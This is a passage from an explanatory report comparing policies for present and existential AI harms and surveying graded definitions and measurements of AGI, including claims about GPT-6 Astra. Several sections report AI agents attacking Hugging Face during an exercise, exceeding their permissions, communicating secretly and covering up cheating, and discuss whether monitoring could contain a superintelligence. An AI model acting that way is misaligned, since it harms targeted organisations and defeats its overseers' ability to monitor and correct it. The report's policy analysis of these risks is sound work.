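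Kasirzadeh offers a weaker version of her argument, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that humanity could survive. That is enough reason for policymakers to watch how the harms interact, even if they haven't settled whether the collapse would be permanent. But Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that every present harm has existential implications. A sexual deepfake can devastate its victim without bringing civilisation any closer to collapse, so a government that ranked present harms by their contribution to extinction would neglect some of the worst ones.

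The two hypotheses also suggest different institutions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh wants central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI and rapid-response plans. For accumulative risks, she wants many regulators to watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She thinks governments can combine the two approaches.

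### What each measure would do

The right measure often depends more on how a harm occurs than on when. Chin recommends checks on customers and better model security to counter deliberate misuse. For accidents, he recommends clearer accountability and studies of why systems failed. Some measures work against several causes. The table compares seven measures that governments and companies have discussed.

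| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps | Helps if smaller failures come first |
| Independent audits | Help if auditors study how people use the system | Help if auditors can examine unreleased models |
| Developer liability | Helps if victims can prove the cause | Helps a little, by encouraging care |
| Evaluation before release | Helps somewhat; many harms depend on later use | Helps against misuse; misses dangers during development |
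| Security of model weights | Little effect | Helps |
| Limits on open-weight release | Mixed | Disputed; may gain some time |
| Slower frontier training | Little effect on models already in use | Helps if rivals slow down too |

**Incident reporting** helps against almost every risk. The AI Incident Database takes its cases from the news, so it misses failures that journalists don't notice. Mandatory reports could cover both a benefits system that wrongly rejects people and an agent that escapes from a test. In July 2026, according to Common Dreams, agents from OpenAI attacked the technology company Hugging Face for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm. In October, the Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) called on the US Congress to require confidential disclosure of such incidents. Confidentiality might make companies more candid, but it would keep the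 reports from outside researchers who study discrimination or fraud.

**Independent audits** help with whichever risk the auditors look for. An audit for bias in hiring needs data on who got the jobs, while an audit for loss of control needs access to unreleased models and records of what they did in tests. A law that requires "an audit" without specifying which kind could easily lead to only one of them.

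**Developer liability** compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is often hard to prove what caused a harm, and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful technology. Liability is even weaker against extinction, because no one would be alive to sue and a company can't lose more than it owns. It could still reduce existential risk indirectly, if the prospect of paying for a smaller disaster made a developer more careful with a model that also posed an existential risk.

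**Evaluation before release** works best when the danger lies in what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and less well when it lies in how people use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender works in marketing or fraud. Testing at release can also be too late to prevent loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an exercise, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped it.

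**Security of model weights** protects the numbers that a model learns in training from theft. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's controls. This security mainly addresses misuse by criminals and hostile states, and lets the developer withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. It does almost nothing about a biased model that a company continues to sell.

**Limits on open-weight release** would restrict developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Developers cannot recall a model once they publish it, and users can remove its safeguards, so limits could make several kinds of misuse harder, from weapons to sexual deepfakes. The limits would also make researchers and small firms more dependent on a few large companies. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 sequel for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government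 Intervention*, puts the best open models only months behind the best closed ones. If so, limits on the most advanced models would gain little time unless they also covered models from other countries.

**Slower frontier training**, as Amodei proposed, would give researchers more time to work on alignment and governments more time to prepare. Existing models would stay in use, so their harms would continue, though job losses might be more gradual. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* reports that President Trump rejected the idea because the United States might lose its lead over China. If only the more careful developers slowed down, the least careful could end up ahead. GZERO Media also points out that a slower pace suits companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

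### The case that the policies conflict

Most of these measures help with one concern without making the other worse, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the two concerns conflict over who should control AI. They see AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, which may change society enormously but which people will adopt gradually and can keep under control. Policymakers who expect this should worry most about people and companies using AI for their own ends, and should therefore spread power and access widely. Policymakers who expect an uncontrollable superintelligence have reason to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations that governments can monitor.

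Narayanan and Kapoor call the second approach nonproliferation. It includes licences to build powerful models, bans on open weights and export controls on chips. Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Against phishing, for instance, they would improve email filters, browsers and staff training. They have several objections to nonproliferation:

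- **It is hard to enforce.** The methods for building AI are widely known and costs keep falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is difficult to obtain, and Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no equivalent.
- **It creates single points of failure.** If thousands of products rely on one model, a flaw in that model affects them all. Computer worms spread in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.
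- **It weakens defenders.** Software developers can use AI to find faults in their own code before attackers do. A restricted model is no help to them, while a determined state can train its own.
- **It can make AI more powerful.** A developer that relies on the model to refuse harmful requests may give it more personal data and more freedom to judge each case. Both would make a misaligned model more dangerous.

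They also object on principle that governments in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count the belief that superintelligence is coming as one of these. But if that belief is true, unrestricted development imposes a grave risk on people who never agreed to it, which weakens the objection.

The objection about enforcement is the strongest, but it is weaker for the most advanced models, because training them still takes enormous numbers of chips, which governments can track more easily than ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the cost is trivial for a rich state. That is true, but a control that stopped everyone except a few states would still reduce the number of people able to cause a disaster. By 2026 they had become somewhat more open to mild controls. They thought voluntary tests before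 release could give defenders time to prepare, and called export controls on chips "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree.

A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, observes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures for resilience into four groups, and expect three of them to help whatever happens: protecting democracy and the free press, building expertise in government, and setting up practical defences such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They are cautious in recommending the fourth group, which includes open models and competition between regulators, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

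### The reply that resilience may come too late

Planning for recovery does not help against a loss from which nobody can recover. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience can meet this objection because they also want to prevent damage, for example by strengthening power grids before anyone attacks them. The dispute is therefore about whether such defences could work.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress, doubts that monitoring and similar controls could contain a superintelligence. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, accepts that these controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and become too capable for them to contain. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and that your own tools are not plotting against you. Spy agencies can't assume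 either, so they vet their staff for divided loyalties as well as locking their files. On this view, developers have to make sure that a superintelligence has acceptable aims, because no filter or firewall would contain one that didn't.

The two sides also disagree about how to treat a risk that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that its true probability could be zero and that research might settle the matter. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction because forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. The project also points to early March 2020, when some commentators thought a Covid-19 pandemic too uncertain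 to plan for. It concludes that people who are very unsure about a danger shouldn't act as though they were sure of being safe.

This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore misalignment until its probability is known, but it does not address the objection that controls might fail within months or put too much power in a few hands. Permanent control of superintelligence by one company or government could itself be an existential catastrophe.

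Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course has a weakness, because a government can repeal a licensing law but can't recall model weights that millions of people have downloaded. This matters little for a model that can do only modest harm, and publishing one model doesn't commit anyone to publishing the next. The case for openness therefore weakens as models become more dangerous, and it depends on tests that can detect the danger before publication.

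Both sides can find support in the attacks of summer 2026. The Korea Times attributes them less to mysterious new abilities than to failures of oversight and engineering, which companies could fix by isolating test systems properly and monitoring them continuously. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's belief in ordinary defences. But leading AI companies had not applied those defences well enough, even though they knew how. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of talk about extinction, also notes that the agents communicated secretly and covered up cheating, and such concealment makes monitoring harder.

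### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People can support the same law for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that those concerned with near-term and long-term AI risks work together on this basis. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where judges can agree on a ruling without agreeing on the theory behind it. In their summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they call overcoming needless divisions in the field particularly urgent. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued in 2023 for separating the assessment of particular risks from the politics of risk, and warned that a quarrel between the camps could leave both kinds of risk unmanaged.

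Stix and Maas described these agreements as a stopgap for urgent problems on which deeper agreement is far off, and warned that such agreements can be too vague to matter. For example, a promise that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" would merely add one more principle to the many that already exist.

Since then, some sources have agreed on policy despite disagreeing about the risks. The Korea Times considers extinction unlikely but supports outside audits, clearer liability and funding for alignment research. GZERO Media expects "crisis risks" such as large cyberattacks, not the end of civilisation, and still wants regulation. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, because attackers will use such an abnormal technology and defenders must not fall behind.

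Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can resolve much. They hope for consensus on measures that help in any future, but a government can't both restrict open models and encourage them. In their 2026 essay, they add that agreement has achieved little. Both camps support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete action from the US federal government on any of these. They blame slow procedures and the number of bodies that can block a decision. If they are right, settling the argument about extinction would not remove the main obstacle to these measures.

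In autumn 2026 the heads of leading AI companies agreed at the White House to internal controls, outside audits and more board oversight. The Korea Times called this a useful start. The agreement is also close to what Stix and Maas warned about, since the commitments are voluntary and one is to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

Policymakers who agree on a list of measures must also decide how to divide resources among them. A regulator with 20 auditors, for example, has to decide how many will examine hiring software and how many will examine unreleased models. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommended that policymakers give most of their time to more urgent risks while making sure that they understand the existential one. A later Brookings discussion, *Can we slow down AI without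 losing to China?* (2026), considered whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats.

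## How does the graded definition of AGI rate a system?

The graded definition rates a system by its performance compared with skilled adults and by its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do. Morris and colleagues last revised their paper on the definition in September 2025, but its ratings of chatbots still date from September 2023.

### Six principles behind the levels

Morris and colleagues hold that any definition of AGI should follow six principles:

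1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. AGI need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. Measure both performance and generality.
3. Require cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills, but not physical tasks.
4. Judge a system's potential, not its deployment.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are hard to score.
6. Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

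The graded definition rates a system's potential, so a system qualifies as soon as someone demonstrates that it can do the required tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. If the definition instead counted the jobs AI had replaced, strict labour laws could keep the same system from counting as AGI for years. Rating potential also lets a government assess a model before its release.

The drawback of rating a system by its potential is that people often get less out of it than it can deliver. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at Level 3 because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but they thought it might be only Level 2 in practice, because most users couldn't write good enough prompts. They also want tests to approximate performance in real use, which is hard to reconcile with judging potential. A tester has to choose between a skilled engineer's prompts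 and an ordinary customer's, and the choice could change the system's level.

The scale for self-driving cars lets engineers and lawmakers discuss a car that steers itself on motorways without first agreeing whether it is "self-driving". Describing progress towards AGI in levels could have the same advantage. Morris and colleagues intend each level to have its own tests, risks and ways for people to work with the system.

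A scale can also accommodate rival definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's loose standard, which the chatbots of 2023 already met, at Level 1. Legg's definition fits Level 2 best, and the one in OpenAI's charter fits Level 4. People who agree about what a chatbot can do may therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### The matrix of performance and generality

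The matrix has six levels of performance, including Level 0 for systems that don't use AI. Each level has a narrow version, for systems that do one or a few tasks, and a general version, for systems that do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
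| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None listed |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None listed |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None listed |
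| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None listed; this would be ASI |

A high narrow rating doesn't bring a system any closer to a high general rating. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein better than the world's top scientists, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. Morris and colleagues call their placement of the examples approximate, and some could easily be rated differently. Deep Blue, for instance, is rated one level below Stockfish, although it beat the world chess champion in 1997.

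The percentiles at Levels 2 to 4 compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This prevents a system from getting a high rating just because few people can do a task. If only one adult in a thousand can translate from Finnish into Hungarian, even a very poor translation program beats 99.9% of adults, though it might rank near the bottom among people who know both languages.

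The comparison group can still be hard to define. A program's percentile in coding depends on whether "skilled adults" includes everyone who can write a few lines of code or only professionals. The highest ratings also require a lot of human data. In a group of 100 skilled adults, one person's score decides where the 99th percentile falls. No sample can prove that a system outperforms every human.

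### How many tasks are "most tasks"?

A general rating is the minimum performance that a system reaches on most tasks. Doing much better on a few tasks does not raise the rating. In September 2023, leading chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging (Level 1) overall because they were still at that level on most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy.

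When a system's abilities are uneven, its level depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose a system is tested on ten tasks. It performs between the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults on six of them: coding, statistics, translation, legal research, summarising and essay writing. On two more, planning a project and teaching a lesson, it falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles. On the last two, learning an unfamiliar game and remembering a client's preferences for months, it is below the 50th percentile but better than an unskilled person.

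| Share required | Tasks needed out of ten | The system's level |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 6 | 3 (Expert) |
| At least 80% | 8 | 2 (Competent) |
| At least 90% | 9 | 1 (Emerging) |

The same system could therefore be rated at the same level as the chatbots of 2023 or two levels above them. The rating also depends on how the testers divide up the tasks. If they split remembering a client's preferences into three separate tasks, there would be 12 tasks, and the six strong results would no longer be more than half. Under the most lenient rule, the system would drop from Level 3 to Level 2, even though its abilities had not changed.

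Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to test, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some, such as metacognitive tasks, should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. They mention 90% only as an example. But elsewhere they write that showing a system isn't AGI at a given level "simply requires identifying tasks that people can typically do" and that the system can't adequately perform. Taken literally, that would let a critic reject a rating by finding a few failures, even if the system passed 95% of the tests.

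"Levels of AGI" doesn't propose a benchmark, on the grounds that choosing the tasks is too complex for one group and should involve several organisations and disciplines. It says a good benchmark would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity, and include some open-ended tasks that people would have to judge. Testers would keep adding tasks to this "living" benchmark, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. A model could therefore lose its rating when testers add a task, even if nobody has altered the model, which would be awkward for any law that refers to a level.

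Other scales from the same period were no more precise. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had shown its staff five tiers, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation, and noted that none mentioned AGI. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposed three levels: Embryonic, Superhuman and Ultimate AGI.

### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify the tasks. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. To decide what the definition involves, he and his colleagues used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research on how people's mental abilities correlate.

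The definition uses ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10 points. Each ability has its own tests, most of them adapted from tests for people. One test of reasoning is the Wisconsin Card Sorting task, in which the test-taker has to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and is told only whether each choice is "right" or "wrong". In one test of long-term memory, the system has to name a person it met the day before.

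| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

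In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the total can't show how much the models of 2026 have improved. That November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its figures for a frontier model from the same table.

The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found the same unevenness, often called jaggedness, in current systems generally, which do well on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks.

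Because the ten scores are added together, a system could have no lasting memory and still score 90 out of 100. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the total as an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a single total can mislead and that other weightings would be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

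Hendrycks and colleagues also think developers can disguise a missing ability. For instance, a developer can make a model seem to remember by pasting weeks of notes into its working memory each time someone uses it, or by having it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who judges a system purely by what it can do might reply that a workaround is good enough for the tasks where it works.

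*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that because the ten abilities are fixed in advance, a developer can't pass by choosing only the tests that suit its model. The same paper criticises the definition for not stating whether it is enough for a model to succeed when prompted. Testers also grade much of the work by hand, so two testers could reach different totals for the same model.

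Even a current total would not convert into one of the graded definition's levels, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't use percentiles of skilled adults. They measure systems against a highly proficient, well-educated person and give no extra marks for exceeding that standard. A model that solved research problems no living mathematician could solve would get the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5. The score therefore can't distinguish an Expert system from a Superhuman one, although it can show that a system falls short of human ability.

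### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers, including Morris and Legg, set out a way to collect the missing human comparisons. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

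Testers would first give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train a model on the answers, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. The testers would then give a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperformed on each faculty. The result is a profile of these percentages, each with an estimate of its uncertainty, instead of a single score.

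Burnell and colleagues want the human sample to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, such as a high-school diploma in the United States. This is an easier standard than the graded definition's comparison with skilled adults. For example, a system could know more medicine than 99% of people who finished high school and still know less than a typical doctor. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would therefore not automatically be Level 4. Burnell and colleagues set a harder standard for breadth, however, because they treat falling below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness, whereas Morris and colleagues require a given standard only on "most" tasks.

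Tools complicate the tests. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. But a rating without tools might describe a system that nobody uses. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, and accept that better software around a model will then make it appear more intelligent. They also stress that a profile of abilities doesn't measure how willing a system is to take risks or how well its values match ours.

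In their paper, Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for three imaginary systems and do not rate a real one. They found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and thought too many of the good tests were public. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests.

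### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

The lack of an agreed test became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, its president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI was here. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test.

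The AGI Society, which promotes research on AGI, compared Astra's published results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Astra had no results on some of these tests, and the society's assessment of the imitation game relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

Many of the available results are impressive. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks). These figures are shares of tasks completed, not percentiles. A system that completes 58% of a set of tasks may be Exceptional if skilled adults typically complete 20%, but only Emerging if they typically complete 90%.

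ARC-AGI-3 does compare systems with people. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to discover both the goal and the rules. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize cautions against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. Success on one kind of puzzle is little evidence of other abilities, such as negotiating a contract or comforting a patient.

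Astra's score on this benchmark also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its internal reasoning between requests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses this figure to promote the model. The higher score better fits the principle of judging potential, because it shows what Astra can do under good conditions, but the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies.

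A developer's other models can make it harder to rate a system. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, which outsiders had yet to confirm, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. As the AGI Society points out, abilities spread across several systems don't all belong to Astra. The graded definition likewise rates one system at a time.

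Critics of the AGI claims used different standards. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A few such failures would refute the claim if AGI must do everything people typically can, but not if it needs to pass only 90% of a benchmark. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney judged the claims by OpenAI's own definition. This standard is demanding because Morris and colleagues match the charter's definition with Level 4.

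The psychologist Gary Marcus, who replied that Huang had given no evidence or definitions, supports a test with a fixed pass mark. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. This 80% threshold applies only to their own list. Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

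Forrester, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, rates Astra as "competent AGI" on its own four-stage scale. This rating is not equivalent to Level 2 of the graded definition, despite the similar name. The first stage of Forrester's scale requires a system to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, while Level 2 requires the performance of a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Forrester based its rating on three abilities, judging Astra strong at building tools, weak at collaborating, and able to learn only within a session.

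On the graded definition, Astra is at least Level 1, since it is far more capable than the chatbots that Morris and colleagues placed there. If a bare majority of tasks is enough, its results in mathematics and computing make Level 2 plausible, or even Level 3. But if a system must pass 90% of the tasks, or be able to learn and retain new skills, the weaknesses Forrester describes could keep Astra at Level 1. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that it remained unclear how well Astra would handle advanced real-world tasks without serious errors.

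OpenAI could narrow this range before there is an agreed benchmark. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers include a model's mixture of performance levels in its documentation. If OpenAI published Astra's percentile among skilled adults for each of several hundred tasks, readers could apply whichever rule they preferred and see how much the choice affected the rating.

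## Which risks does the definition place at each level, and how is that meant to help policymakers?

Knowing a system's level is useful to policymakers mainly if it helps them predict the dangers the system will pose. Morris and colleagues therefore give examples of risks at the levels of their scale. They made these predictions in 2023, qualified most of them with words such as "likely", and discussed them in only a few paragraphs.

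### From misuse to existential risk

| Level of general AI | Expected risks | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Emerging) and 2 (Competent) | Accidental, incidental or malicious misuse; tasks done wrongly | Mostly what people do with the system |
| 3 (Expert) | Job losses and economic disruption, but fewer errors | AI's effects on the economy |
| 4 (Exceptional) | Many of the concerns about existential risk, such as a system that deceives its operators | A system pursuing aims its makers did not intend |
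| 5 (Superhuman, or ASI) | The same concerns, plus a military advantage for the first country to get there | Unintended aims; rivalry between states |

Morris and colleagues expect most risks below the Expert level to come from human actions, and they expect the same of every narrow system, however well it does its one task. Since misuse can cause harm of any size, an existential catastrophe could begin well below Level 4, for example with a narrow program that designed viruses better than any scientist. The paper's wording allows for this, since it places "many concerns" about existential risk, not all of them, at the top two levels.

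Morris and colleagues expect AI to replace human labour in more and more industries at the Expert level (Level 3). It isn't obvious why this wouldn't start at Level 2, since a Competent system already matches the median skilled adult and many employers might prefer it if it cost much less than a human worker. In a note to the paper's table of levels, Morris and colleagues also write that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change".

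The prediction that errors will decline at the Expert level is plausible for any single task, but the total number of errors could still rise if people use the system more. If a system's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and hospitals respond by using it for ten times as many decisions, the number of errors doubles.

The order in which a system acquires its skills also affects its risk. Morris and colleagues give the example of an AI that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Its overall level would not reveal the danger, because another system could reach the same level by learning those skills in the opposite order.

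Some risks depend on how fast AI moves between levels. If progress outpaces regulation or diplomacy, relations between countries could become unstable. Morris and colleagues also think that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level especially quickly. But a level describes a system at one moment, so a diplomat who knows that the best systems are at Level 3 still can't tell how soon one will reach Level 4.

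### Six levels of autonomy

Risk also depends on what people allow a system to do. Morris and colleagues describe this with a separate autonomy scale, which runs from people doing everything themselves to an AI agent acting alone. The names can be confusing because "Expert" is Level 3 on the capability scale but Level 4 on the autonomy scale.

| Autonomy level | Who does the work | Example | Capability likely to make it practical | Example risks |
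|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People | Sketching with a pencil | None | Those that already exist |
| 1: Tool | People control the task and automate the dull parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
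| 3: Collaborator | People and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided relationships with AI characters; rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, while people guide it or do parts of the task | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass job losses; widespread ennui; less belief that humans are special |
| 5: Agent | AI acts alone | Independent personal assistants | Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment; concentration of power |

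A model's capability limits which of these arrangements will work well, but people still choose among them. A hospital could use a model to answer doctors' questions, or it could let the same model order treatments without anyone's approval. In the second case, a wrong order could reach a patient before any doctor noticed.

Morris and colleagues give several reasons for allowing a system less autonomy than it could handle. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, learners would still need to practise and be tested, some people would drive for pleasure, and others might have to take over when sensors failed in extreme weather.

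Governments could regulate what a system is permitted to do without first agreeing on its level. A law could require a person to approve every large payment or every change to a power grid, whichever model proposed it. It would be weaker against systems that exceed their permissions, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Companies would also have a commercial reason to resist it, since human approval is slow.

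The two scales are only loosely connected. Morris and colleagues think an AI consultant probably has to be at the Expert level if it is narrow, but only at the Emerging level if it is general. They reason that a general system may do some tasks far better than its overall level suggests. An official who knows only the overall level doesn't know which tasks those are.

At the top of the autonomy scale is the agent, which Morris and colleagues assume acts as people intend without constant supervision and knows when to consult them. Yet they list misalignment as an example of the risks that agents introduce. The likeliest explanation for this apparent contradiction is that the table lists the capabilities a system needs to fill a role successfully. Companies can give a system full autonomy before it has those capabilities, and misalignment could then do harm at a much lower level than Exceptional.

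### The policy argument in premises

Morris and colleagues don't spell out why levels would help policymakers to prioritize nearer risks, but their argument seems to need three premises:

1. Treating AGI as a single endpoint hides the risks that come before it.
2. Dividing the path to AGI into levels reveals those risks.
3. Policymakers who see the earlier risks will rank them better.

The paper offers little support for the premise that treating AGI as a single endpoint hides earlier risks. It cites people who treat AGI as the point at which extreme risks begin, but doesn't show that they overlook everything before that point. Local officials in the United States were worried about surveillance and biased hiring systems in mid-2023, months before Morris and colleagues published their proposal. The agenda of the Bletchley summit, which leaned towards existential risk, fits the premise better.

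The claim that levels reveal earlier risks has more support. Over-trust, manipulation and radicalisation can happen without a highly capable general system, and Morris and colleagues put them in the same scheme as misalignment. But these examples come from the autonomy scale, which would be just as useful without the levels of AGI. The paper's discussion of risk also doesn't mention discrimination or surveillance, two of the present harms that critics raise most often.

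Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. They call a fuller analysis of the risks at each level "a critical step" towards a classification that could guide research and policy. They wrote this in 2023 and kept it in the September 2025 revision.

Morris and colleagues suggest that an AGI benchmark could include tests of dangerous abilities such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry, so that a rating came with information about particular threats. They lean towards including these tests because most such abilities also have good uses, but they would run them in isolated environments. They accept that a public test could help malicious developers, who might train a model to do well on it. They also propose matching some of the tests to Anthropic's safety levels, which link dangerous abilities to safeguards.

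The paper assumes that policymakers who see the earlier risks will rank them better. To rank risks, a government has to estimate how likely and severe each one is and what it would cost to reduce, and a risk's level provides none of these estimates. Researchers could test the assumption by asking two groups of officials to divide a budget among the same list of risks, arranged by level for only one group.

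### How lawmakers used the levels of driving automation

Morris and colleagues compare their scale to one for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering organisation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself in all circumstances). American regulators have used the SAE scale in crash-reporting rules, while British lawmakers built their scheme around a single test.

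In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires certain companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) takes its definitions of Levels 1 to 5 from the SAE standard but uses only two categories for reporting. The first is Level 2, at which a car can steer and control its speed while the driver pays attention throughout, and the second combines Levels 3 to 5, at which the system does all the driving in at least some circumstances. Companies don't have to report crashes that involve only Level 1 systems.

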